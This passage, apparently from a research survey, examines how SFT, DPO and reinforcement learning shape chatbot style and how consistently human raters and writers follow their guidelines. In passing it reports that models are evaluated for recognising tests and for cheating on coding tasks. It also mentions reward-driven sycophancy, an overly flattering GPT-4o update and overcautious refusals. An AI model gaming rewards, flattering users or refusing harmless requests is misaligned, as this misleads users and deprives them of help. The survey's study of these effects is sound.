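- choosing the wrong action in a dilemma about alignment
- recognising that the prompt was a test
- answering harmful requests, or refusing harmless ones that looked harmful
- cheating on a programming task that rewarded fast code

The team also ran 50,000 anonymised user prompts through the models and used automatic raters to look for particular behaviours. Across the tests, the SFT-only models scored much like the production models, which surprised the team. The team concluded that pretraining and SFT together produce most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties.

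The team warns against overstating how far this applies to other model families and says it may change in future versions of Gemini. They also say that many of the cases flagged in the user prompts are probably false positives. Such errors could make two models look more alike than they are, because both would get a similar number of them. The comparison also combines all the later stages, so one stage could have cancelled the effect of another.

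None of these tests measured style. A production model could refuse the same requests as its SFT-only version and still write longer answers with far more bullet points.

### Style at successive checkpoints

Direct measurements of style after each stage are scarce. Most come from Tülu 3 and the OLMo models, whose developers release checkpoints from every stage. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the recipe these models share. SFT uses existing instruction datasets and model-written demonstrations. DPO then uses synthetic preferences, so the rater is typically a model. Finally, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that pass an automatic check.

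The most detailed comparison, *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), uses fiction. The researchers cut off human-written stories partway through and had four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue them. Another model converted each continuation into numbers that represent its style separately from its content. The researchers then measured how far the model's styles were from the human authors' styles, where zero would be a perfect match, and how much style varied from one story to another. These are the results for stories from *The New Yorker*.

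| Checkpoint | Distance from human style | Variation between stories (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.25 | 6.03 |
| After SFT | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| After DPO | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| After RLVR | 0.52 | 0.52 |

SFT and DPO both moved the model away from the magazine's style, by 0.16 and 0.12, while RLVR made almost no difference. The SFT figure is less reliable because it also includes the effect of a different prompt. The base model received only the beginning of the story, while the other checkpoints received it in a chat format with an instruction to continue. The DPO figure doesn't have this problem because it compares two checkpoints that were prompted the same way.

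Li and colleagues also had each checkpoint continue the same opening five times. The five continuations varied in style 83% as much as the base model's after SFT, and about 40% as much after DPO and RLVR. Most of the loss of variety between stories therefore happened at the SFT step, while most of the loss between attempts at the same story happened at the DPO step. This fits the account in which SFT copies a mixture of forms and preference training amplifies the favoured one.

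By the end of training, the model wrote in much the same style whatever text it was continuing. The human authors' styles differed by up to 0.61 between *The New Yorker* and two collections of non-professional fiction, but the model's continuations of the same sources differed by at most 0.01.

Differences in emotional tone also shrank. In continuations of *New Yorker* stories, the share of sentences that expressed conflict fell from 47% in the base model to 7.5% in the finished model, compared with 20% for the human authors.

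### One phrase, stage by stage

Peng and colleagues give the clearest count of a single habit, the Mandarin version of "not X, but Y". In the two model families with a DPO checkpoint, its frequency rose more during DPO than during SFT. The table shows the change in uses per 10,000 characters.

| Model family | Change at SFT | Change at DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | +0.02 | +0.15 |
| OLMo 2 | +0.08 | +0.12 |

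These numbers are very small. In OLMo 2, excluding answers that hit the length limit turns the increase at SFT into a decrease.

The comparisons don't clearly explain why the phrase's frequency increased more at DPO. Only 86 of Tülu 3's roughly 272,000 chosen answers contained the phrase, compared with 75 of the rejected ones. After Peng and colleagues adjusted for answer length and the share of Chinese text, neither dataset showed a clear preference for it. DPO may have made the phrase more common indirectly, by favouring some broader feature of style that tends to come with it. If so, counting a phrase in the preference data would not predict how often the trained model uses it.

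Researchers have also tried to trace the habit of using stock names in fiction. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four recent models and found that 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Mara" and "lighthouse". In the post-training data for Olmo 3, these words appeared in 3.0% of the SFT stories, 8.0% of the preferred DPO stories and 10.9% of the stories for reinforcement learning.

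The words were most concentrated in the later stages, but the SFT data contained far more of these stories in total, 2,092 compared with 548 for DPO. Hamilton and Mimno counted words in the training data but left out the rejected answers, so it is unclear whether the words were more common in the preferred DPO answers than in the rejected ones. They also did not test the checkpoints, so either stage could have taught the habit.

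### The same methods with different data

Which stage changes a model most can also depend on the data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared two 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 that went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in the same order. The Think version's demonstrations were reasoning traces from two teacher models, while the Instruct version's came from a wider range of sources. The researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers varied in meaning. The table gives each stage's effect on this variety as a percentage of the base model's.

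| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The Instruct and Think versions both lost about two-thirds of their variety, but DPO accounted for much more of the loss in Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that SFT on such narrow data had left Think with little variety for DPO to remove. The two versions were also trained on different preference data, so the demonstrations may not fully explain the difference.

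Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after its own SFT, yet it recovered a median of 40% of the variety the Think model had lost. This resembles Liu and colleagues' finding that a second round of SFT can replace what the first one taught.

Variety of meaning and variety of style can move in opposite directions. In Think's stories, the score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while the score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The study therefore shows that the balance between stages can shift with the data, but it can't show which stage has more influence on tone or layout.

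### Does preference training change style more than opinions?

The diagnosis in *Value Drifts* suggests that preference training should be able to change style. A feature can spread through preference training if the two answers in a pair differ in it and raters tend to prefer one version. Few ordinary pairs differ in their stance on abortion, but almost all differ in length and wording, and many differ in layout.

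Because these differences are so common, even a weak preference can have a large effect, as it did when PPO more than doubled the length of answers on WebGPT. By contrast, when Bhatia and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, no stance on abortion moved by more than 13 points. These results come from different models and use different units, so the contrast is only suggestive.

The range of behaviour a model has before preference training may also matter. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large Language Model Post-Training* that SFT can make a model capable of new behaviour, while preference training on a fixed dataset usually reshapes behaviour that is already there. After SFT, an assistant can already write short and long answers, with or without lists, so preference training has many existing styles to reinforce. When the model almost never takes a particular political stance,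 there is less existing behaviour to reshape, although the results for abortion show that sufficiently clear contrasts can overcome this.

Some evidence points the other way. In Nik Khah and Bahreini's study, SFT made stories more predictable and DPO slightly reversed the effect. In the OLMo fiction experiment, SFT moved the model slightly further from human style than DPO did, although the change of prompt makes that comparison uncertain.

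A direct test would measure style and opinions in the same checkpoints after training on the same pairs. Researchers could extend Bhatia and colleagues' experiments to do this by counting the words, lists and hedges in the answers that GPT-4o classified by stance. If those counts changed sharply during preference training while the stances barely changed, the explanation based on differences within pairs would have much stronger support.

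## How closely do raters follow their written instructions?

Preference training can strengthen any feature that raters tend to choose, so a developer who wants a particular style needs to influence their choices. Written guidelines are the obvious way to do this, but they often leave unclear which of two answers is better, and raters apply them inconsistently. More precise instructions seem to help. But most of the evidence concerns safety, correctness or overall preference, and direct tests of rules about length or layout are missing.

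### Why a comparison needs judgement

Suppose a user feels tired and has trouble concentrating. One answer urges them to see a doctor and mentions depression, diabetes and a brain tumour. Another tells them to relax and get enough sleep. A rater whose guidelines favour both referring people to experts and reducing anxiety still has to decide which goal matters more.

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, use a similar example to explain what they call discretion, the room that principles leave for a rater's own judgement. For each principle $c$, they set $p_c$ to 1 if it favours the first answer, −1 if it favours the second and 0 if it favours neither. Every pair of answers then falls into one of three cases:

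- Consensus: at least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other.
- Conflict: two principles favour different answers, so $p_c \times p_{c'} = -1$ for some $c$ and $c'$.
- Indifference: every $p_c$ is 0.

The principles determine a rater's choice only when they agree on which response is better. When they conflict, the rater has to decide which principles matter more. When they favor neither response, the rater needs some other reason to choose, which could be a taste for longer answers or for bullet points.

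Adding principles doesn't necessarily solve this. It leaves fewer pairs where no principle favours either response, but it probably creates more conflicts between principles. More specific principles, however, take less judgement to apply. Buyl and colleagues give the example of a rule to maximise length, which anyone could apply by counting characters. Rules about style could therefore be unusually easy to follow, if the guidelines contain them and raters know what to do when those rules conflict with other goals.

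### How often raters went against a consensus

Buyl and colleagues call a choice arbitrary if it goes against a consensus:

$$\text{arbitrariness} = \Pr(\text{rater chose the disfavoured answer} \mid \text{consensus})$$

A rater who guessed at random would score 50% on this measure. The researchers applied it to the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF (HH) and to PKU-SafeRLHF (PKU), so the results concern safety behaviour rather than style. They used 21 principles, and GPT-4o judged which answer each principle favoured.

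| Who chose | HH | PKU |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| Reward models the researchers trained on the raters' choices | 21.8% to 22.9% | 13.1% to 13.6% |

The principles conflicted in another 15% to 20% of pairs, where neither choice counted as arbitrary. In HH, raters' choices in these cases most often agreed with principles such as rejecting cruelty and avoiding racism, and least often with being helpful or obedient, though no principle prevailed every time.

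These figures don't show that raters disobeyed their instructions. Buyl and colleagues borrowed the principles from an earlier project, Collective Constitutional AI, and the raters had probably never seen them. Anthropic had largely let the HH raters use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. GPT-4o could also misjudge which answer a principle favoured, and its mistake would count against the rater. There can be a consensus even when only one principle favours an answer and the other 20 favour neither. A rater who then chose the other answer because it was clearer would count as arbitrary.

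The reward models went against the principles almost as often as the raters did, which suggests that many of the raters' departures followed a pattern. If the departures had been purely random, a good reward model would have learned the principles and rarely gone against them. The result could also mean that the reward models weren't very accurate.

Developers can also shape raters' choices by deciding whom to hire. Buyl and colleagues note that OpenAI selected its InstructGPT contractors partly for their agreement with its researchers. Some of OpenAI's standards may have entered the data this way without appearing in any guidelines.

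### What agreement between raters can show

Without access to the guidelines, researchers often measure how often raters agree. The rates vary considerably, and they come from different tasks.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT contractors with one another | about 73% |
| Anthropic's researchers with the HH raters | 63% |
| 50 new participants with the existing HH labels | 56.1% |
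| Raters of 300 pairs of model-written answers | almost 80% |

The third figure comes from *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), and the last comes from *TaP* (2025), which puts agreement in other datasets at 60% to 75%.

A simple model relates these figures to how often raters choose as the developer intended. If two raters independently make the intended choice with probability $a$, they agree with probability

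$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

Agreement of 73% corresponds to $a$ of about 84%. But raters don't choose independently if they share a taste. If two raters both pick the longer answer when the guidelines favour brevity, they agree with each other but both break the rule. High agreement can therefore come from shared habits as well as from clear instructions.

Low agreement between raters is also hard to interpret. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) separate three reasons why people give different safety labels. Some people misunderstand the task, such as by judging the whole conversation when the instructions cover only the model's answer. Others interpret vague wording differently, such as whether a ban on offensive language covers quoting it in a lesson. Others have different values. Better training could fix the first problem and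 clearer guidelines could fix the second, but neither would remove the third.

Raters who follow the guidelines faithfully and consistently could still reward different styles if they interpret a word like "helpful" differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that one rater may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical.

Some disagreements between raters are about style. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 disputed comparisons from each of two datasets to find out why raters disagreed. The causes it lists include how much detail an answer should contain and how it should be organised, both of which it treats mainly as matters of individual taste.

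Written guidelines don't always settle questions of style. For *BenchPreS* (2026), three people judged whether an assistant should apply a user's stated preferences in a given situation. The guidelines required them to reject anything that would introduce an inappropriate tone or conflict with communication norms. Even so, a distinctive layout could strike one person as more readable and another as out of place in a formal message. The researchers kept only unanimous judgements, so the benchmark excludes the cases where the judges' tastes in style differed most.

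### Would the same rater choose the same answer again?

A rater's choices can also change from one day to the next. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten participants returned after three days and judged some of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

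| First judgement | Same answer preferred again |
|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

The sample is too small to give precise rates, and 17 out of 29 could easily be due to chance. But Meta's reward model for Llama 2 was also least reliable on slight preferences, which are common in judgments of style. The researchers decided to test their own models only on the stronger preferences.

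Wu tested whether raters would notice if someone changed their choice. The 50 participants picked the better of two answers and then justified their choice on another page. For four trials per participant, that page showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as their choice. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, saw a different and partly wrong answer on the next page, and praised it as specific and accurate.

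This result casts more doubt on raters' explanations than on their choices. Participants chose before the swap, so an ordinary rating interface would have recorded their choices correctly. They may also have forgotten which answer they picked, since the two were no longer side by side. Still, a developer who asks raters to explain how they applied the guidelines can't assume the explanations describe how they chose.

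### Labels without a settled preference

Ghafouri and colleagues go further and argue in a position paper that some labels reflect no preference at all. In PRISM, the dataset of conversations about values, they found 44 cases where one person scored exactly the same exchange twice and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant scored the same short greeting 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

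The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the content offered no plausible basis for a stable preference. In another 14, raters seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot, depending on which consideration came to mind. For example, one rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Because the researchers selected cases where the scores had changed, these proportions don't show how common such labels are overall.

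They also studied harm ratings, which concern safety. On three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent in meaning, about 29% of people's ratings differed by more than 15 points between the two wordings. The less consistent raters also tended to see less harm, so their inconsistency didn't simply average out.

The raters gave scores from 0 to 100, which may be less stable than comparisons. A rater who is generous one day and strict the next could give very different scores and still rank two answers in the same order. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They also argue that carelessness alone wouldn't explain why the raters' inconsistency varied with the wording and content of the prompts.

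Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose another source of inconsistency, the rater's mental state. They suggest that raters under prolonged stress may begin to favour different answers, and that a model trained on their choices might offer emotional validation unusually quickly or strongly. This would be a change in style, but they have not measured it. Their paper sets out a hypothesis, predictions and a plan for testing them.

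### When inconsistency matters for style

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that, for inconsistent labels in general, collecting more data tends to cancel out the effects of raters' states when those states push choices in different directions, but it won't remove a bias that most raters share.

The reweighting formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose the guidelines tell raters to prefer answers without lists, and they comply in 71% of the relevant pairs, about the rate at which HH raters followed a consensus. With $\beta = 0.1$, preference training would multiply the odds of an answer without a list by

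$$\left(\frac{0.711}{0.289}\right)^{10} \approx 8{,}000$$

A rule that raters often break could still determine the assistant's style if they break it at random and the reward model learns the rule. Someone who had read the guidelines could predict this effect. A habit that raters share would grow in the same way, but a reader wouldn't expect it if the guidelines never mention it.

Random errors may also do some harm. Wu trained reward models on HH after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in some pairs. With the original labels, the correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16. When Wu swapped half the pairs at random, which left nothing to learn about what raters preferred, it was 0.39, though Wu used a different type of correlation here. Noisy labels could therefore push a model towards longer answers even if no rater wanted them.

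Noise in preference labels can be hard to detect. Swapping 10% of the labels reduced the reward models' accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Errors did more damage on pairs that were hard for a reward model to separate, and raters are probably least consistent on those same pairs.

### What better instructions can change

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), which collected judgements of answers to questions about images, provides the clearest evidence that instructions matter. In pilot rounds, some raters objected to ambiguous details, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The researchers then told raters to focus on major errors and omissions and explained what these were.

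After the changes, all three raters agreed 75% of the time on whether an answer was correct, up from 61%. When they compared two answers, the rate of what the researchers call non-disagreement rose from 63% to 75%. If each rater independently gives the intended verdict with probability $a$, all three agree with probability $a^3 + (1-a)^3$, so the first increase corresponds to $a$ rising from about 85% to 91%, which would cut individual mistakes by more than a third.

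However, this wasn't a controlled experiment. The researchers changed the instructions over several pilots, and practice could have contributed to the improvement. They also hired experts at $250 an hour. Asking raters to focus on major errors makes agreement easier because they disregard minor matters, so the result doesn't show that instructions can make people agree about style.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. The same raters labelled three similar sets of pairs with different amounts of help, and the researchers trained a reward model on each set. The starting model scored an average of 71.0 across several benchmarks.

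| What raters received | Reward model's score |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and a guideline for each pair | 72.1 |
| A full protocol, with search engines and other tools | 74.2 |

The guidelines added 0.7 points. The three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so this gain could be mostly chance. The full protocol had a larger effect, but it combined more detailed instructions with tools for checking facts and code, and those tools would do little to help a rater judge tone. The benchmarks measured how well the reward model judged answers, and the study doesn't report whether raters' preferences for length or format changed.

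The strongest experimental evidence that people can learn to apply a rule comes from a study that used routes rather than text. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of a vehicle's short routes across a grid. Each move subtracted a point, and coins and the destination added points. The researchers trained some people to prefer the route with more points and others to prefer the one with better decisions. Each group's choices closely followed the rule it had learned.

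Changing only the wording of the question had a weaker effect, significant for some rules and settings but not others. In a follow-up, the researchers trained people on a rule and then asked them to apply it in a new setting. For one rule, people's choices in the new setting did not follow it at all, possibly because the training had tired them. A similar failure would matter for chatbot guidelines, since raters constantly have to apply them to new subjects.

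Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI warn in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) that without precise instructions for raters, safety data can make a model overcautious or judgmental. They had a model grade answers against explicit rules instead, including one against judgmental refusals. This method scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety behaviour, compared with 91.7 for training on human feedback. Because it replaced the human raters as well as their instructions, the difference doesn't show how much clearer instructions would have helped the raters.

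Even detailed instructions can leave gaps. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had models rank answers using Claude's constitution, Anthropic's public statement of how its assistant should behave. They then estimated how much each of 89 behaviours contributed to the rankings. The resulting reward favoured sycophancy, which the constitution discourages, until the researchers corrected it. A preference for a particular tone could enter the rankings in the same way, although sycophancy is a behaviour rather than a style.

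### The missing tests

None of these experiments measured how changing a rule about length or layout affects raters' choices. A researcher could do this by making pairs of answers that differ only in whether they use a list, and randomly giving raters guidelines that favour lists, discourage them or don't mention them. The difference between the first two groups would show how much instructions can affect raters' choices, and the third group would show what raters prefer without guidance on lists.

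None of these studies measured how closely writers follow their guidelines either. That would be easier to measure for style, because a researcher could check each demonstration for lists, greetings or excessive length without inferring the reason for a choice. The closest evidence is Meta's finding that people differed more when writing answers than when judging them, so writers may depart from their instructions at least as much as raters do.

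## Why might guidelines for writers predict style better than guidelines for raters?

Guidelines for writers may predict an assistant's style better because of how training uses each kind of data. SFT roughly copies what the writers wrote, including their mistakes, while preference training can turn a slight leaning among raters into a fixed habit. A rule for writers should therefore be easier to recognise in the finished assistant, even if writers break their guidelines as often as raters do.

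Outsiders can predict an assistant's style from writers' guidelines only if the guidelines contain rules about style. The best-known published and leaked documents contain few such rules for writers and more for raters.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published

In an appendix, Ouyang and colleagues include excerpts from their instructions to raters, but none from any instructions to writers. They asked raters to favour answers that use clear language, don't ramble and don't repeat information from the question. For borderline cases, they suggested that raters choose the answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which leaves the decision to personal taste.

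InstructGPT's answer about Lori breaks the rule on repetition because it begins by restating a definition the user had supplied. But the rule comes from the instructions for the final evaluations. OpenAI had raters prioritize helpfulness during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the evaluations. OpenAI also revised the instructions throughout the project, so the rule may never have applied to the training data.

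Anthropic largely left its raters to their own intuitions, but it also gave them a page of detailed instructions, excerpted in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Anthropic told them that a user with a practical request wants a concise reply without irrelevant questions, that a user in a difficult personal situation may need empathy, and that the assistant should always be polite and friendly.

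One example on the page is about introducing a new dog to a cat. The researchers criticise a reply that admires the pets and asks for a description, because it delays help. They praise one that gives sound advice without sounding too certain and suggests a vet or trainer for serious problems.

Some of the finished assistant's sample answers fit this advice. The assistant turned a recipe into a bare list of ingredients, while InstructGPT included quantities. It encouraged a depressed user to see a therapist and added, "I truly care about you". But it answered the serendipity prompt by repeating the user's definition word for word before giving an example. This took 39 words, while the InstructGPT contractor used 14. Anthropic printed the median of 17 attempts, as ranked by its reward model, so it didn't choose these samples for effect.

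This assistant had no SFT stage with human demonstrations, so there were no writers' guidelines to compare. Anthropic started from a model it had trained to behave as if its prompt contained sample conversations, and those conversations presumably influenced the assistant's style too.

According to *Llama 2*, Meta asked writers for answers that were informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless. It asked raters to choose the more helpful or the safer answer, depending on the task, and defined helpfulness as fulfilling the user's request and providing the requested information. Neither description specifies a length or a layout.

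Meta seems to have controlled the writers' style more through hiring and editing than through rules. Candidates took a timed test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, and Meta's staff later graded their answers to at least six prompts. A separate team then reviewed the finished demonstrations and could edit their structure and style. Someone who read only the request for "clear" answers would not know what style these editors preferred.

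### What the leaks add

Most leaked or reported guidelines with a clear role are for raters. Alba (2023), in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, describes documents that contractors shared with Bloomberg. Raters employed by Appen compared Bard's answers using six-point guidelines covering qualities such as specificity, coherence and how recent the information was. They could have as little as three minutes per task.

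Other contractors, employed by Accenture, wrote answers for Bard. They might write a poem about dragons in Shakespearean style one day and debug code another. They told Bloomberg that their job was to submit as many creative responses as possible each day, which is a target for output rather than a rule about style.

Google replied that some raters may have been judging tone and presentation, not accuracy. It also said that the ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models". If so, the raters' guidelines could show what Google valued but not how it trained Bard.

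More recent accounts also describe raters working from guidelines or rubrics. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) quotes the Guardian's report on a GlobalLogic worker whose projects included Gemini. She chose the answer that best matched the guidelines and rated it for violations. A freelancer for Outlier, a platform for AI training work, told Nieman Lab that she used a rubric to rate answers. For a cover letter, she checked whether the tone was proper, so she still had to decide what a proper tone was.

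It is harder to tell whether two larger leaks contained guidelines for writers or for raters. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* summarises Business Insider's review of 85 documents that the contractor Scale AI had left in public Google Docs. At least seven were Google manuals that described Bard's weaknesses, such as trouble with complex questions, and explained how contractors should address them. Writers and raters could both use such a manual. Meta's files included standards for how expressive a chatbot's speech should be, so they concerned the style of speech rather than of written answers.

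Inc. magazine found guidelines from Surge AI, whose contractors help train Claude and other models. According to Futurism, the guidelines cover safety topics such as medical advice and hate speech. They set standards for what a chatbot should do but reveal little about how it should sound. Either a writer or a rater could apply these standards.

### How a rule reaches the model

Suppose a developer doesn't want its assistant to open answers by praising the user's question. A writer who follows this rule starts with the answer, and SFT makes the assistant more likely to do the same. The rule can fail only if a writer breaks it or the model doesn't imitate the writing. The developer can also search the demonstrations for praise and delete it before training.

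A rater can apply the same rule only when one answer follows it better than the other. Raters usually have no control over which answers they compare, and Bard's raters didn't know where the answers came from. Anthropic partly avoided this problem by letting some raters edit an answer and recording the edited version as better than the original, but this affected less than 10% of the data from its final round of collection.

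Even when only one of the answers contains praise, a rule against praise may conflict with something more important. If the answer with praise is accurate and the other is wrong, a careful rater will choose the accurate one. The resulting label counts in favour of praise, although the rater followed the guidelines correctly.

Raters may also like something that their guidelines discourage. Anthropic warned its raters that the assistant often invented websites and told them to treat links with great suspicion, but they still often preferred answers with links that didn't work. This example concerns accuracy more than style, but it shows that raters can favor an appealing feature despite a clear rule.

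The reward model may then learn the wrong feature, such as a colder tone instead of directness, and reinforcement learning would amplify it.

When OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT, it attributed the assistant's wordiness to raters who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive, and to excessive optimisation of the reward. It didn't mention any instruction to reward length. If this explanation is right, people who had read the raters' guidelines could have failed to predict one of the assistant's most obvious habits.

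### A rule about length

The difference between the two routes is easier to see with numbers. Suppose a developer tells raters to ignore length. In 70% of pairs they do, so the longer answer wins half of those. In the other 30%, they fall back on habit and choose the longer answer 80% of the time. Overall, the longer answer wins

$$0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.59$$

or 59% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the reweighting formula multiplies the odds of a long answer by $(0.59/0.41)^{10}$, which is about 38. If the reference model wrote long answers 20% of the time, the trained assistant would write them about 90% of the time.

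Now suppose the developer tells writers to be brief. Of the writers, 70% obey and write a long answer only 20% of the time, when the question needs one. The other 30% ignore the rule and write long answers 80% of the time. The share of long demonstrations is

$$0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.38$$

and ideal SFT would reproduce that 38%. Someone who expected full obedience would have predicted 20% in both cases. The prediction would be wrong by 18 percentage points for the writers' rule and by 70 for the raters' rule, although both groups broke their rules equally often.

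This comparison is slightly unfair to raters, because they were told to ignore length while the writers were told to be brief. The next table adds two cases in which the developer asks raters to prefer shorter answers. In the first, they choose the shorter answer in 70% of pairs and choose by habit in the rest. In the second, brevity ranks below accuracy and helpfulness, so raters choose by brevity in only 10% of pairs, by considerations unrelated to length in 60%, and by habit in the remaining 30%. The reference model again writes long answers 20% of the time.

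| Rule for raters | Longer answer wins | Long answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore length | 59% | 90% |
| Prefer shorter answers; the rule decides 70% of pairs | 24% | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 |
| Prefer shorter answers; the rule decides 10% of pairs | 54% | 55% |

The last two rows have the same rule, but long answers disappear in one and become almost three times as common in the other. To predict which will happen, an outsider would need to know how often the rule determined the choice and how raters chose when it didn't.

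The exact percentages depend on the same simplifying assumptions as the earlier example about lists. Weaker amplification would narrow the gap between the two routes. At $\beta = 1$, the raters told to ignore length would raise the share of long answers only from 20% to 26%.

### When preference training follows SFT

The calculation so far has treated the two kinds of training separately, but most of the assistants discussed here went through both. If SFT produces a model that writes long answers 38% of the time, and the raters who were told to ignore length then favour long answers 59% of the time, the finished assistant writes long answers about 96% of the time. Even if every writer had obeyed the brevity rule, the figure would have been 90%, so neither set of guidelines would have predicted the result.

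A serious problem for the argument is that a habit from the demonstrations survives only if raters are indifferent to it. The writers' guidelines should therefore be most useful for predicting features such as British or American spelling or the wording of a standard opening, and much less useful for length and bold text, which raters often favour.

InstructGPT may illustrate the problem, since its demonstrations were mostly short but its answers to simple questions were sometimes long. The evidence is weak, because the demonstrations and the complaints about long answers concern different prompts. OpenAI also used the reward model's scores to choose its final SFT model, so raters' tastes influenced the style even before reinforcement learning.

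Later training can also remove something a model had learned. Meta found that its third round of preference training left Llama 2 worse at writing rhyming lines than earlier versions. Meta corrected this by training later versions on the best answers from all previous rounds.

Commercial assistants may change many times after release. In 2025, OpenAI reported that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it the previous May, each with new post-training. It withdrew one update because the model had become too flattering. According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. No one could have predicted that change from the guidelines for the original demonstrations.

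### A raters' rule that did predict style

In at least one case, a rule for raters seems to have predicted an assistant's style well. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and they suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much.

When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT's answer began, "There is no way to accurately predict what will happen". The answer listed factors such as the size of the cannonball and the distance to the pumpkin before mentioning that the pumpkin might break, though Ouyang and colleagues think it would probably explode.

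Someone who had read the instruction to reward humility could have predicted more hedging, though perhaps not on a simple question about a pumpkin. OpenAI only suspects that the instruction caused the hedging, since it didn't train a second model without that instruction. But this is the clearest published example of a link between a guideline and a stylistic habit, and the guideline was for raters.

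A guideline for raters therefore predicts style best when it describes a visible feature, raters agree with it, and few other considerations compete with it. It then predicts the direction of the change, but amplification makes the size hard to predict.

### Habits that writers bring with them

Writers have unwritten tastes too. Meta found that models trained on demonstrations from different vendors could perform markedly differently. It didn't report whether the models' style also differed, but writers with different training and backgrounds may well interpret a word like "clear" differently.

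Writers may also borrow a style from a model. When people wrote conversations to train ChatGPT, OpenAI gave them model-written suggestions to help with the assistant's answers. A phrase could have passed from those suggestions into the demonstrations without appearing in any guidelines.

Training should magnify such habits less when they come from writers than from raters. But SFT can exaggerate a habit too, as it did with questions in essay feedback.

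### Shared guidelines and detailed criteria

Writers and raters may not always have separate guidelines. Ouyang and colleagues wrote instructions that the same contractors used for both writing and comparing answers. Meta tested candidates on both skills. If one style guide covers both roles, an outsider can't learn more from the writers' guidelines than from the raters'.

Even if writers and raters share a guide, it could affect the model mainly through the demonstrations. If SFT makes the model follow a rule in 95% of its answers, fewer than 10% of independently sampled pairs will contain one answer that follows the rule and one that breaks it. Raters then have few chances to enforce the rule, although a small number of consistent labels can be enough to change a reward model.

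Detailed scoring criteria challenge the argument more strongly. If raters score tone, length and layout separately, the developer can see how they judged each one and decide how much it should count. GPT-4 showed a weaker preference for formatting in UltraFeedback, where it graded answers on specific criteria, which suggests that such criteria can help.

Mercor's *Writing great instructions*, a data vendor's advice to its customers, suggests criteria such as conciseness, formatting and tone. An outsider could learn more about an assistant's style from a rubric like this than from Meta's request that writers be clear. But the list also includes completeness, which will often favour a longer answer than conciseness does, so the outsider would need to know how the developer weighted the two.

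A leaked rubric may not include the weights for its criteria, and it can quickly become outdated, as OpenAI's frequent revisions show. Leaks also depend on which workers talk to reporters and which files someone forgets to protect. So the fact that few style rules for writers are public doesn't show that developers seldom give writers such rules.

### How to test the prediction

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that researchers needed to study how different instructions to contractors affect the data they produce and the model trained on it. *Value Drifts*, which tracked opinions, and *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which varied the raters' instructions, address parts of this question. Neither changed the writers' guidelines or counted features of the finished assistant's style, so they don't test the prediction directly.

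A direct test would vary the two sets of guidelines independently. Researchers could prepare three versions for writers, one that encourages lists, one that discourages them and one that doesn't mention them, and three matching versions for raters. They would randomly assign writers and raters to the versions. Training the same base model on each writer group's answers would produce three SFT models. Each group of raters would then compare answers from each SFT model, and training on those comparisons would produce nine assistants.

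The researchers would give all nine assistants the same new prompts and count the lists in their responses. The effect of the writers' guidelines would be the difference in list counts between assistants whose writers were encouraged to use lists and those whose writers were discouraged from using them, averaged over the three versions of the raters' guidelines. They would calculate the effect of the raters' guidelines in the same way. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show how much of each difference was due to chance.

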